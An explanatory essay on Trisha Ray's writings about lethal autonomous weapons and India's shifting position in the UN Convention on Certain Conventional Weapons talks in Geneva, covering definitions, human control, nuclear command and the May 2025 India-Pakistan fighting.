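# Trisha Ray on lethal autonomous weapons and India's position in the UN talks in Geneva

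## Who is Trisha Ray, and what are the Geneva talks about?

Trisha Ray, a technology policy researcher, described India's position on autonomous weapons as "ambivalent by design" in the 2020 essay *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. The essay is about the UN talks in Geneva, where states have discussed since 2014 whether to regulate weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. The talks run by consensus, so a state that deliberately keeps its options open can hold up a treaty as effectively as one that opposes it outright. If India's ambivalence is deliberate, more time and better definitions won't end it unless the interests behind it also change.

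### Ray's career and writings

Ray earned a BA in journalism at Lady Shri Ram College in Delhi and an MA in security studies at Georgetown University. She worked as a programme assistant at the Asia Society Policy Institute in Washington, where she wrote about AI policy in Asia and security relations between India and the United States. In one article from that time, *Slow and Steady*, she wrote that India was a latecomer to the AI race but had been working on defence uses of AI for three decades.

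Trisha Ray was a junior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in Delhi, by December 2018, and deputy director of its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology by February 2023. She then moved to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and was writing for it by August 2023. According to her Atlantic Council biography, she is now an associate director and resident fellow at its GeoTech Center.

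Her work on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear forces consists of four pieces of writing and an interview:

- *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a paper for ORF. What could such weapons do for "middle powers", her term for states such as India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines, and how would human accountability shape their use?
- *India Must Take the Lead in the AI Norms Race* (2019), a short article. Why should AI never command nuclear weapons, and what should Indian diplomats do about it?
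- *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* (2020). Why does India take an active part in the talks and yet warn against prohibitions?
- Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Trisha Ray*, an undated interview. What can the talks achieve if a complete ban is unlikely?
- *South Asia's Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (2023), an article for The Diplomat. Would AI make the nuclear rivalry between India, Pakistan and China more dangerous?

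The interview probably dates from early 2021, because the next one in the same weekly series, *In Conversation With Professor Rahul Dé*, mentions Google's dismissal of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020.

Ray has published little on military AI since then. The 2023 article concerns nuclear forces, and she wrote it while still at ORF. In January 2025 she was one of ten contributors to *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) commented on a Biden administration policy. Its summary combines the experts' opinions without attributing any to her. Her 2026 articles concern civilian AI. DFRLab's author page, *Trisha Ray*, lists pieces from that year on India's AI talent and on the United Arab Emirates as an AI power, and more recent entries on industry self-regulation and how relying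 on AI agents may weaken people's judgement. Her published views on autonomous weapons come from her ORF years, and the work on AI agents doesn't show what she thinks about those weapons now, although its subject sounds close to that debate.

### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general rules on joining and on adding protocols. The prohibitions are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

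States can join the convention without accepting every protocol. In July 2023, 126 states belonged to the convention, 115 to its protocol on incendiary weapons and 97 to the one on explosive remnants, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Any member may propose a further protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers outlawed a weapon before anyone had used it, which gives people who want to prohibit autonomous weapons early a precedent.

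Adopting a new protocol is much harder than proposing one because the CCW decides by consensus, so any member state can block it. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), some critics accuse states that are developing autonomous weapons of using this rule to stall a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it.

Ray described both features in the interview, though a little loosely. She said that all parties must agree before a new protocol can come into force, which conflates adopting a protocol with joining it. A protocol is adopted only if no member objects, but it then binds only the members that choose to join. The protocol on explosive remnants is in force even though 29 of the convention's 126 members haven't joined it. India could therefore let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then stay out of it. This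 option may not make a veto less likely, since a state may well object to a protocol it never means to join because the text would still set a standard by which others could judge its conduct.

### The talks from 2014 to 2024

CCW members took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 a review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired it until 2018. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and CCW members endorsed all eleven that November. Progress then slowed. The group issued no report for 2020, which UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* attributes to the pandemic. It met three times in 2021 but still could not agree on how to record its discussions.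 In 2023 the members gave it a more definite task, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Since 2024 the group has worked on those elements under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, using a draft known as the rolling text.

The words "without prejudging its nature" leave open whether the result would be binding. States had disagreed on that for years. Digital Watch lists four options that were already under discussion in 2018: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures.

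Ray's 2020 essay mistakenly places the talks under the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body in Geneva. The confusion may have arisen because Gill chaired the GGE while he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. Bedavyasa Mohanty, an ORF fellow who attended the first session, distinguishes the two in The Wire's *Amidst Calls for a Ban, India Leads the Debate*, as does Ray in her 2018 paper, where she names the CCW. The mistake doesn't damage her argument about India, which depends on what Indian diplomats said and hardly at all on which body they were addressing.

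### What the guiding principles contain

The eleven principles are the main thing the GGE had agreed on before the rolling text, and they create no new legal duties. Under the first, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. IHL obliges those who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Under another principle, people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as quoted in PAX's *Convergence* (2019). In 2019, the group added the principle that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law.

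Under other, more practical principles, states should secure the weapons against theft and cyberattack, assess risks during design and testing, and check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the protocol to make this last check, but India has not joined, as Ray points out in the 2018 paper. Another principle is that work under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, which fits India's own concerns about development.

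Ray lists three "basic policy guidelines" in the 2018 paper and seven "broad principles" in the 2020 essay. Both lists are condensed. The longer one, for example, omits risk assessment. In the 2018 paper, she calls human accountability the most significant principle and treats the rest as corollaries. The GGE did not adopt that ranking.

### Lethal autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

Ray defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can detect, select and attack targets without human intervention. In the 2020 essay, she keeps this definition but drops "lethal" from the term. She acknowledges that no international legal definition exists, and small changes in wording alter what the term covers. IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a 2025 brief from a defence research institute in Delhi, uses the phrase "limited to no intervention", which would include some weapons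 that Ray's definition excludes.

The widest and narrowest definitions are much further apart than that, as two examples in Ray's essay show. Human Rights Watch counts systems that can select and engage targets, and many unmanned systems already have such functions. Britain's defence ministry reserved the term for machines capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which Ray writes exist only in science fiction for now. A ban based on the first definition would cover weapons that states already own, while one based on the second would cover none of them. In the interview, Ray called the lack of a common definition the most fundamental gap in the talks. She suspected that states avoid settling it because a definition would decide which technologies any future rules cover.

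Much of the argument is about a person's role in firing the weapon. Ray's example in the 2018 paper is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea deployed along its border with the North. In one mode, the gun detects a target, alerts an operator and waits for permission to fire, so the operator is "in the loop". In its fully autonomous mode, the gun needs no permission. Anyone who is watching and can stop it is then "on the loop". Without such a person, people are "out of the loop" from the moment they switch the gun on. Ray reports that after criticism of the autonomous mode, South Korea chose to have a human operator always decide whether to fire.

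In the middle position, with a person on the loop, a gun attacks unless someone steps in. Ray concedes that this is close to full autonomy. How much control the supervisor has depends on whether there is time to notice a mistake and stop it. In the 2023 article she gives a far larger example, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation, also known as Dead Hand. It automated the trigger and launch, but an operator could shut it down.

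### Control and accountability

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control, which means that people must keep real control over the selection and attack of targets. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument on meaningful human control. It has been unclear from the start what "meaningful" requires. Mohanty's impression from the 2017 session was that delegates accepted a bare minimum, such as being able to cancel an attack on realising that civilians are in danger. But he also found that few of the countries that endorsed meaningful human control could explain what it entailed. The United States offered a different formula, an "appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force".

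Human accountability is a separate matter, because a person can be answerable for an attack without having much control over it. If a commander leaves the sentry gun in its autonomous mode overnight and it kills a farmer, the commander can be held to account for switching it on, even though no person chose the target. An operator who approves every shot within a second, with no means of checking what the camera shows, is in the loop and answerable too, but has very little control. Ray tends not to separate these ideas. In the 2018 paper, she treats putting a person in or on the loop as the way to build accountability into a weapon.

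The distinction helps explain why CCW members could agree on accountability in 2019 while control stayed in dispute. A state that accepts only accountability can still field a fully autonomous weapon, provided that someone answers for it. A requirement for meaningful human control would rule this out. By November 2024, the rolling text had moved some way towards such a requirement. According to Digital Watch, that month's draft would prohibit using LAWS without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase combines language from both camps and leaves states much room to argue over what a given context requires.

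## What does Ray think autonomous weapons are good for, and where must a person decide?

In her 2018 paper, Ray tried to work out what different contexts require, and gave people one role on a border, another in a city and a third at sea. She took this approach because she thought the debate focused on the wrong countries. The United States wants autonomous weapons to keep its military lead, and China wants them to challenge that lead. Ray argues that middle powers have their own reasons to want LAWS. South Korea is running short of soldiers, and India has mountains, deserts and a long coast to guard. She also doubted that anyone would stop the great powers from building these weapons. By then, 26 countries had called for a ban, but four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had rejected one.

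Her other main claim is that human accountability usually helps the mission. Ray concedes that it could sometimes make LAWS less effective, but the missions she has in mind are meant to reduce casualties and keep borders calm, and careless killing defeats both aims. International humanitarian law can hold states, and to some extent individuals, accountable, but not machines. Whoever deploys an autonomous weapon must therefore decide who will answer for it, which limits where they can use it.

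### Borders, cities and the sea

South Korea expected to lose 13 million people, a quarter of its population, by 2060. Its border with the North also holds an estimated 1.1 million mines, which make foot patrols dangerous. India has plenty of people, and its Border Security Force numbers more than 250,000, but its members serve for long periods in harsh conditions. In the Home Ministry figures that Ray cites, more of them had died by suicide (529) than in action (491). Her paper and her 2020 essay give different years for those figures.

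For borders, Ray mostly proposes surveillance. Fixed sensors and robotic vehicles would watch the border and report anything unusual to a person. India already had a pilot scheme that combined thermal cameras, radar and balloons, though delays and a lack of skilled staff were holding it back. Armed units linked to the sensors would be used once a conflict starts. Ray offers two versions of the human role. In the first, as with South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, an operator authorises each shot. One operator can control several guns, so a shrinking army can cover more ground. In the second, a person would only supervise. Ray calls this ethically fraught, but thinks the extra speed could make such a system a first line of defence and even a deterrent.

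In cities, the problem is the risk to civilians. By Ray's figures, the conflict in Kashmir killed 40 civilians and 75 police officers and soldiers in 2017, compared with 15 civilians the year before. The civilians at risk are often Indian citizens whose cooperation the army needs, so each wrongful death also damages the campaign. Her other example is Marawi in the Philippines, where a battle with fighters linked to Islamic State displaced 98 per cent of the population.

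Ray imagines an urban operation in stages. A swarm of small drones maps the district, finds where people are gathered and tags hospitals and schools for protection. A commander then adjusts the plan. Troops enter under a swarm of armed drones that shields them from air attack, while other aircraft bring supplies and armoured robotic vehicles carry out the wounded. Ray thinks a fully autonomous force is out of reach in such an operation because machine learning is too unreliable, and her own evidence of progress supports this. She cites Sony researchers who trained an image-recognition system in about four minutes, which is impressively fast, but the system was only 75 per cent accurate.

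Ray writes that accountability is both more essential and more difficult in a city than in a militarised zone. She wants national laws to provide for it, partly to stop governments from using these systems against peaceful protesters. Yet she would give people less say over each shot in cities, where there are the most civilians. She would have skilled operators supervise the systems rather than approve every action, because approving each one on a crowded battlefield would require too many decisions, and a few seconds' delay could lead to deaths.

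At sea she is stricter. The Indian Navy has a harbour defence system at Mumbai and Visakhapatnam that can detect and track intruders but cannot act against them. Ray would add armed aerial and underwater vehicles, which could inspect a vessel, warn it, fire warning shots and try to stop it without killing anyone. If it came to lethal force, a person with the proper authority would have to decide, because nobody can build diplomatic judgement into the machine. Indonesia's intruders, for instance, include Chinese fishing boats. Her claim that accountability helps the mission is most convincing here, since a ship usually leaves time for a decision and sinking the wrong one could start an international crisis. She also recommends autonomous mine clearance, which would spare human crews and involves no attack on anyone. (The paper credits India with two working minesweepers in one place and none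 in another.)

Many of these uses fall outside Ray's own definition of LAWS, which excludes a patrol boat that needs permission to fire, mapping drones, supply aircraft and mine clearers. Her case for LAWS rests on the supervised border system and the armed swarm over the city. A treaty that required a person to authorise every attack would still allow most of the benefits she lists.

### Can a supervisor keep up?

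Both remaining uses rely on supervision. Armies have supervised automated air defences for decades, and the record is discouraging. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, reviewed the research in 2026. The group attributes much of that record to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, which gets worse as time runs short.

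Two accidents with the American Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this can happen. In one, a Patriot hit an allied Tornado jet less than ten seconds after detecting it. The army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human action. Later a tactical director ordered launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically attacked another friendly aircraft. The precaution had kept a person formally in control, but that person did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do.

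According to the group, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. It proposes a legal minimum of five. These numbers are a rough guide at best, since one of the studies cited for them is a laboratory experiment on automated driving. Still, they raise a problem for Ray's reasoning about cities, because if events move too fast for an operator to approve each shot, the operator probably can't catch the bad ones either.

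Requiring a person's approval is no guarantee either, because that person may have little chance to check the target. A paper on escalation in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites press reports that human review took about 20 seconds per target when Israel used its Lavender system to generate targets in Gaza.

The weapon's target matters here. Ray's urban swarm is meant to stop enemy drones, and if it fires only at drones, a mistake is much less likely to kill someone. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt urgent defensive systems from its five-second rule. A border gun that fires at people is harder to justify. The SGR-A1 attracts Ray because it saves manpower, but an operator who watches several guns has less attention for each.

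### What India should do before it buys

Ray's recommendations concern institutions more than weapons. India was short of AI specialists, so she wanted the armed forces to train them jointly with universities. She also wanted each service to set up a Futures Command, modelled on the US Army's, to plan purchases over the long term. Sujeet Samaddar, a retired naval officer, had told her that the services focus too much on what goes into a weapon and too little on what it should achieve. Under her plan, a command would set a problem, invite private manufacturers to bring prototypes and let soldiers try them.

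Ray wanted each command to have a committee on human accountability, which would write rules on, for example, when a naval patrol may use lethal force outside a conflict. Ray also wanted every AI system the military acquires to go through failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and look for ways to limit them. The list would include cyberattacks and images designed to fool the software.

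India could do all this without joining the protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, which makes the proposal practical. But this kind of analysis catches only the failures that engineers foresee, and machine-learning systems often fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, the US military's image-analysis system. It was trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An Indian system that worked on the desert border could fail in Kashmir for a similar reason. The committees would also sit inside the organisations that buy the weapons, so they would not be very independent.

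Near the end of the paper, Ray limits her argument to democracies with some transparency, where the public can hold the state to account for needless deaths and the state therefore wants to avoid them. She accepts that this rules out some middle powers. She does not say how much transparency is enough, or whether a generally open democracy is open enough about a counter-insurgency.

### Why AI must not command nuclear weapons

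Ray took a firmer position in her April 2019 article for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. She wrote that Indian diplomats should insist that AI can never be a nuclear commander. She also wrote that no nuclear system should be completely autonomous, and that every decision on the use of force should involve a human chain of command. If she meant the rule about a chain of command to cover conventional weapons too, it need not contradict her earlier paper, because a commander who orders a supervised weapon into action is part of such a chain. The rule doesn't specify how much that commander must know about each attack.

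Ray's immediate worry was China, which had reportedly placed acoustic sensors in the Mariana Trench and begun developing unmanned submarines that use AI. She thought China was doing this partly to protect its nuclear forces from the United States, but argued that it would still create first-strike instability with India. In such a situation, a state has reason to use its nuclear weapons early because it fears losing them to an attack. She also cited research suggesting that Chinese strategists worried more about missing a real attack than about acting on a false alarm.

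She contrasted this with two Soviet officers whose judgement helped prevent nuclear war. Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Ray argued that AI performs well only on narrow tasks, while nuclear deterrence involves military, diplomatic and economic considerations. That argument is weaker now that AI is less narrow. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, describes general-purpose models that can be adapted to many military uses. Her simpler point, that technologies fail, still holds, and a nuclear launch leaves no chance to correct the failure.

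Ray saw an opportunity for India because some Chinese scholars were worried too. One concern was that commanders who risk no casualties will take chances they would otherwise avoid. She wanted India to build on its role in the CCW and press for international standards on how transparent and explainable military algorithms must be.

### Would autonomous weapons calm a conflict with Pakistan?

In the 2018 paper, Ray suggests that an autonomous conventional system, fed by a surveillance network, could "potentially eliminate Pakistan's escalatory tactical nuclear arsenal before it can be used". Pakistan developed these weapons partly in response to India's plans for a rapid conventional offensive. Her suggestion is very hard to reconcile with the views described above. On the next page she calls autonomous border systems a plausible tool for preventing and de-escalating conflicts.

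Presumably she means that a war without those weapons would stay conventional. But Pakistan would see the threat coming. McClafferty (2026) explains in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* that a large imbalance in nuclear forces can leave the weaker state with a choice to "use them or lose them". A conventional threat to the weapons would create the same pressure. Pakistan could scatter them or let officers in the field decide when to fire, and either precaution would make a mistaken launch more likely. Ray feared the same first-strike instability from China, but her proposed system would cause it more directly, because China was trying to protect its own arsenal and her system would destroy another country's. India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would do little to reassure Pakistan, which would lose its weapons either way.

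The wider claim about de-escalation is less settled, and Ray says the dynamics need further study. The paper in The Forge argues that unmanned weapons tempt leaders into risks they would not take with pilots. Its best example is from February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel hit Syrian air defences near Damascus. Yet the paper also reports war games by the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which losing a drone provoked less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The two findings may both be right, because if losing a drone matters less, states will send drones into more dangerous places and also respond more mildly when they lose them.

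### The fighting of May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 also provided some evidence. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), this was the first drone warfare between them.

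Neither military reacted to the drones with extreme alarm. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) places them in a "murky middle ground" between artillery, which the two armies often exchange across the line dividing Kashmir, and ballistic missiles. This lends Ray's view some support. But the drones also made it harder to tell who was retaliating against whom. India called its 8 May drone strikes a proportionate response to a Pakistani attack the night before. Pakistan denied that attack, so the Indian strikes looked like fresh aggression to the Pakistani public. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, an article for Ray's former think tank, likewise warned that drones offer deniability but lead to more miscalculation. Brookings adds that a drone that disables an important radar could provoke disproportionate retaliation,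 because the other side may take it for the start of something bigger.

The most worrying strike was a missile attack on 10 May, when India hit Nur Khan airbase, close to Pakistan's nuclear command. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and concluded that the escalation was mostly deliberate, but that this strike carried the greatest risk of inadvertent escalation. Former Indian officers said the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could still have seen it as a threat to its ability to retaliate. The Stimson Center is less concerned, noting that the nuclear planning offices are over a kilometre from the base, though it adds that nobody outside yet knows how Pakistan interpreted the signal. A system built to find and attack nuclear weapons would surely cause more concern than a strike near nuclear command, even if a person approved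 each shot.

The fighting offers much less evidence about autonomy itself. India reportedly used two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harop and the Harpy, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. The manufacturer's loitering munitions attack on an operator's command, according to Dawn's *All you need to know about Israel-made Harop drones used by India*. The Harpy comes closer to Ray's definition of LAWS, since weapons of its class can select and attack targets without a person firing each time. Press reports and debris indicate that India used it, but they do not show how much autonomy its operators allowed.

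These weapons also achieved little against air defences. In *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs describes the number of systems they neutralised as almost negligible compared with the number of drones launched. Radars reveal their position when they transmit, so a missile launcher that stays silent and keeps moving should be even harder to find. The strike Ray describes on Pakistan's tactical weapons therefore looks doubtful as well as dangerous, although Pakistan might fear it even if it wouldn't work.

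Weapons with more autonomy could escalate a conflict by accident, a risk that barely arose in 2025. Deccan Herald's *Loitering munitions a gamble in the sky* predicts that loitering munitions will become more autonomous, and warns that one could cause such an escalation by hitting the wrong target. India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake in 2022, in peacetime, and McClafferty thinks a similar accident in May 2025 could have looked like a deliberate attack. If an autonomous weapon caused such an accident, India might need time to find out what had happened, and Pakistan might have to respond before getting an answer.

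## Why does Ray call India's position "ambivalent by design", and does the description still fit?

India has many uses for autonomous weapons and has warned against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions on them, but it also joined the Geneva talks at the start and supplied the GGE's first chair. Ray wrote her 2020 essay to explain this combination. In her account, India's interests in security, its AI industry and public trust conflict, so its diplomats take a position loose enough to protect all three.

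On security, Ray adds some aircraft that India was already developing to the uses in her earlier paper. One was the Ghatak, an unmanned plane from the state's defence research organisation. The armed forces complained that state laboratories worked so slowly that equipment was nearly out of date when it arrived, and the government had begun to court start-ups. Involving start-ups ties the military interest to an economic one, because the techniques that guide a weapon, such as computer vision, also have civilian uses. Ray argues that heavy rules would inhibit innovation. Gill, the former chair, told her in 2019 that India was aware of the development opportunities as well as the security aspects.

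She also thinks India's position reflects a habit learned from nuclear diplomacy. India has long called for nuclear disarmament that is "global, verifiable and non-discriminatory", and it distrusts agreements that limit its ability to defend itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and India could join only by giving up its own. India's equivalent fear now is that new rules would preserve the lead of the first countries to build autonomous weapons.

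Her evidence on public trust is thinner. She cites a 2019 Ipsos poll in which 50 per cent of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share of any country surveyed, and 37 per cent opposed them. Opposition had risen six points since 2017, and accountability was the main worry. But the poll was conducted online, so it missed Indians without internet access. Ray also mentions that the authorities had used facial recognition to identify protesters and had shut down the internet more than 350 times in about five years. These are good reasons for citizens to distrust the state with such weapons, but they don't show that this distrust influenced India's negotiators.

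Her best evidence on this point is India's statement at the first meeting of experts in 2014. India wanted legal controls that would not encourage states to settle disputes by force just because one side expected fewer casualties. That is in tension with Ray's own case for LAWS, in which fewer Indian casualties are one of the main benefits.

The public statements and the interview with Gill that Ray relies on show that the position suits India's interests, but they don't establish that the ambivalence is deliberate. A government that hadn't made up its mind, or whose ministries disagreed, might have said much the same things. India's later actions are a better test, because a deliberately ambivalent government would keep the same options open each time instead of shifting its position, as an undecided one probably would.

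### Three camps that overlap

Ray sorts states into "absolutists", "laissez faireists" and "regulators". The absolutists want a complete ban. Pakistan, the first to call for one, in 2013, feared that developing countries without the technology would suffer most, while Morocco worried about an arms race. By October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 30 countries in favour of a ban. The laissez faireists, twelve states that include the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and South Korea, oppose a treaty. The regulators fall between these two groups, and many of them want a new instrument, binding or otherwise. Ray places India among the regulators, along with China, whose position she calls equivocal at best.

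Ray puts Chile in two camps. She counts it as an absolutist because it considers letting machines decide who lives inhumane, and as a regulator because it proposed a binding instrument on human control with Austria and Brazil. The two positions can be consistent, since a treaty requiring human control is one way to stop machines from making that decision. But Ray's categories mix up how much a state would prohibit with whether the rules should be binding, so "regulator" covers both Austria, which asked for a binding instrument, and India, which called prohibitions premature. Ray reports that Britain and Australia also called a sweeping ban premature, yet she puts them in the laissez-faire camp.

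IDSA grouped the countries differently in 2025. It kept India among the regulators but moved the United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea into that group, and put Austria, Brazil and China in the "ban coalition". It added that India and the United States lean towards a further group, led by Russia, which considers existing law sufficient. Readers therefore learn little about India's position from the label "regulator". It is more useful to ask which weapons India would prohibit and whether the prohibition would be binding.

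### The definition of March 2019

At the GGE's meeting in March 2019, India set out five characteristics of an autonomous weapon. In Ray's summary, such a weapon would:

- function independently after launch or activation, until the terminal phase;
- navigate, track a target and adapt to changes around it;
- tell friendly forces from opposing ones;
- take its own decisions, as opposed to carrying out pre-programmed actions under set conditions;
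- learn, so that it can choose a course of action in an unfamiliar situation.

If a weapon must have all five, hardly any weapon qualifies. An unsupervised sentry gun that fires at whatever crosses a line would not, because it follows a pre-programmed rule and learns nothing. Nor would a munition that dives at any radar transmitting on a chosen frequency. The requirement to tell friend from foe is especially odd, because it excludes machines that attack without being able to do so, which are more dangerous than those that can.

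Ray observes that this brings India close to Britain, whose definition is similarly demanding. She sees India's definition as a natural extension of its wish to protect innovation. But rules on a weapon need not restrict the technology inside it. IDSA points out that the CCW bans blinding lasers but not other lasers. India's security interests explain such a narrow definition better than its AI industry does.

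### From a political declaration to a narrow ban

For the next few years, India wanted a political declaration, which commits governments publicly but creates no legal duties. Its ambassador at the talks, Anupam Ray, who shares Trisha Ray's surname, argued for one repeatedly. *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) proposed basing it on the eleven guiding principles. The ambassador also said, without citing evidence, that the public prefers an approach that recognises the technology's benefits. In March 2024, the ambassador said that India favours binding arms control instruments as a matter of principle, but that much more work must come before "meaningful negotiations" on one for autonomous weapons.

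That work included agreeing on a definition, which the ambassador's August 2024 statement made the group's priority. But under the consensus rule, a state that insists on a definition first can delay a treaty indefinitely by rejecting every definition proposed.

India gave more detail in a May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper defines a weapon as fully autonomous if people are out of the loop while it identifies, selects and engages a target. This definition is much wider than the one from 2019 because it no longer requires the weapon to learn or cope with unfamiliar situations.

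The working paper also introduced limits on what any rules should cover. India wanted them to apply only to lethal weapons designed for use against humans. They would exclude weapons already in use with a person in or on the loop, as well as uncrewed vehicles, though India did not specify whether this includes any weapons the vehicles carry. The rules would govern how armies use a weapon and what effects it has, not the underlying technology, and each state would implement them in line with its own policies.

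Within those limits, India supports a ban on using fully autonomous LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. It wants "appropriate regulations" on the use of all other LAWS. It also lists safeguards that states could adopt voluntarily, including automatic deactivation, testing, and training for operators and commanders. Several of these resemble the checks that Ray wanted the Indian military to adopt in 2018.

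### What would the ban add?

India's ban would add very little to existing law. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with IHL. The ban would restate that rule for a small group of the weapons it covers, and would leave states free to develop and stockpile them.

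A specific prohibition can add to the general rules of war. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans a type of weapon, so nobody has to prove first that a particular laser breaks those rules. India's working paper contains no test for deciding which autonomous weapons fail to comply, and national implementation would let each state judge its own weapons.

Ray's examples show how much the rules would leave out. South Korea's sentry gun operates with a person in the loop, so India would exclude it. Without an operator, the gun would count as fully autonomous, but the ban would apply only if no army could use it lawfully, and an army arguably could in a mined strip that civilians never enter. The rules cover only weapons designed for use against humans, so they wouldn't apply to the armed swarm that Ray imagined over a city, which is meant to shoot down other drones.

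According to the Carnegie Endowment, seven European states, including France and Germany, made a proposal similar to India's in 2022. It would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and require the rest to comply. India's list of exclusions weakens its version further. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, objects to definitions that exempt a weapon because a person authorises the final strike, since states can then use such weapons without any special rules. It recommends that India stop treating human control as a reason to leave these weapons unregulated and make it a condition for using them.

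India's approach to accountability is also selective. In its working paper, India places ultimate responsibility on the human operator or user and asks the GGE not to prejudge the responsibility of states, which other bodies are discussing. Yet India also wants to hold governments accountable for aiding terrorists who misuse LAWS, presumably with Pakistan in mind. An operator who is given a badly designed system is easy to blame for its failures, and India's wording does little to prevent that.

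### Human control before launch

The rolling text's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" was still in dispute in September 2025. India (2025) told the GGE on 2 September that it was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase, but that the group had agreed on "judgement" in 2019 and on "control" in 2023 without linking the two. It worried that combining them would create unclear obligations for the design and use of weapons. India also said that it interprets the phrase as not requiring continuous human involvement while a system operates, and as allowing people to meet the requirement through decisions they make when designing and programming the weapon and planning its mission.

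Ray's rule for the sea is much stricter, because it requires a person to make any decision to use lethal force. Suppose the navy programs an armed patrol boat to attack a certain kind of vessel in a certain area, and the boat then meets a foreign fishing crew that its planners never considered. Under India's interpretation, people may have exercised enough control before the boat left port, but Ray's rule requires someone to look at the fishing vessel and decide whether to attack it.

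India's view has some merit, because commanders already launch weapons they cannot recall, and they exercise judgement by choosing the time, place and target. That works when little can change between the decision and the strike. Takshashila proposes in its brief that weapons able to loiter for long periods should have no autonomy in engaging targets, because the risk of misidentification grows with time. India itself asked the GGE whether factors such as the complexity of the environment should affect the control required. If so, planning before launch may be enough for a missile that flies at a warship for two minutes, but is unlikely to be enough for a boat that patrols for a week.

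### India's votes at the United Nations

India's votes in the General Assembly have changed more than its arguments in Geneva. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, and India cannot block them because they pass by majority.

| Resolution on LAWS | For / against / abstaining | India | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 / 4 / 11 | Against | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 / 3 / 15 | Abstained | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
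| December 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | In favour at the committee stage | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) asked the secretary-general to collect views on the weapons and placed the subject on the next year's agenda. India opposed the resolution, while even China and Israel only abstained. The Carnegie Endowment suggests several reasons for this, including the GGE's expertise, its earlier work, and its support from the major military powers. These can't be the whole explanation, because in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), the United States also rejected any parallel process that would undermine the GGE, but then supported the resolution.

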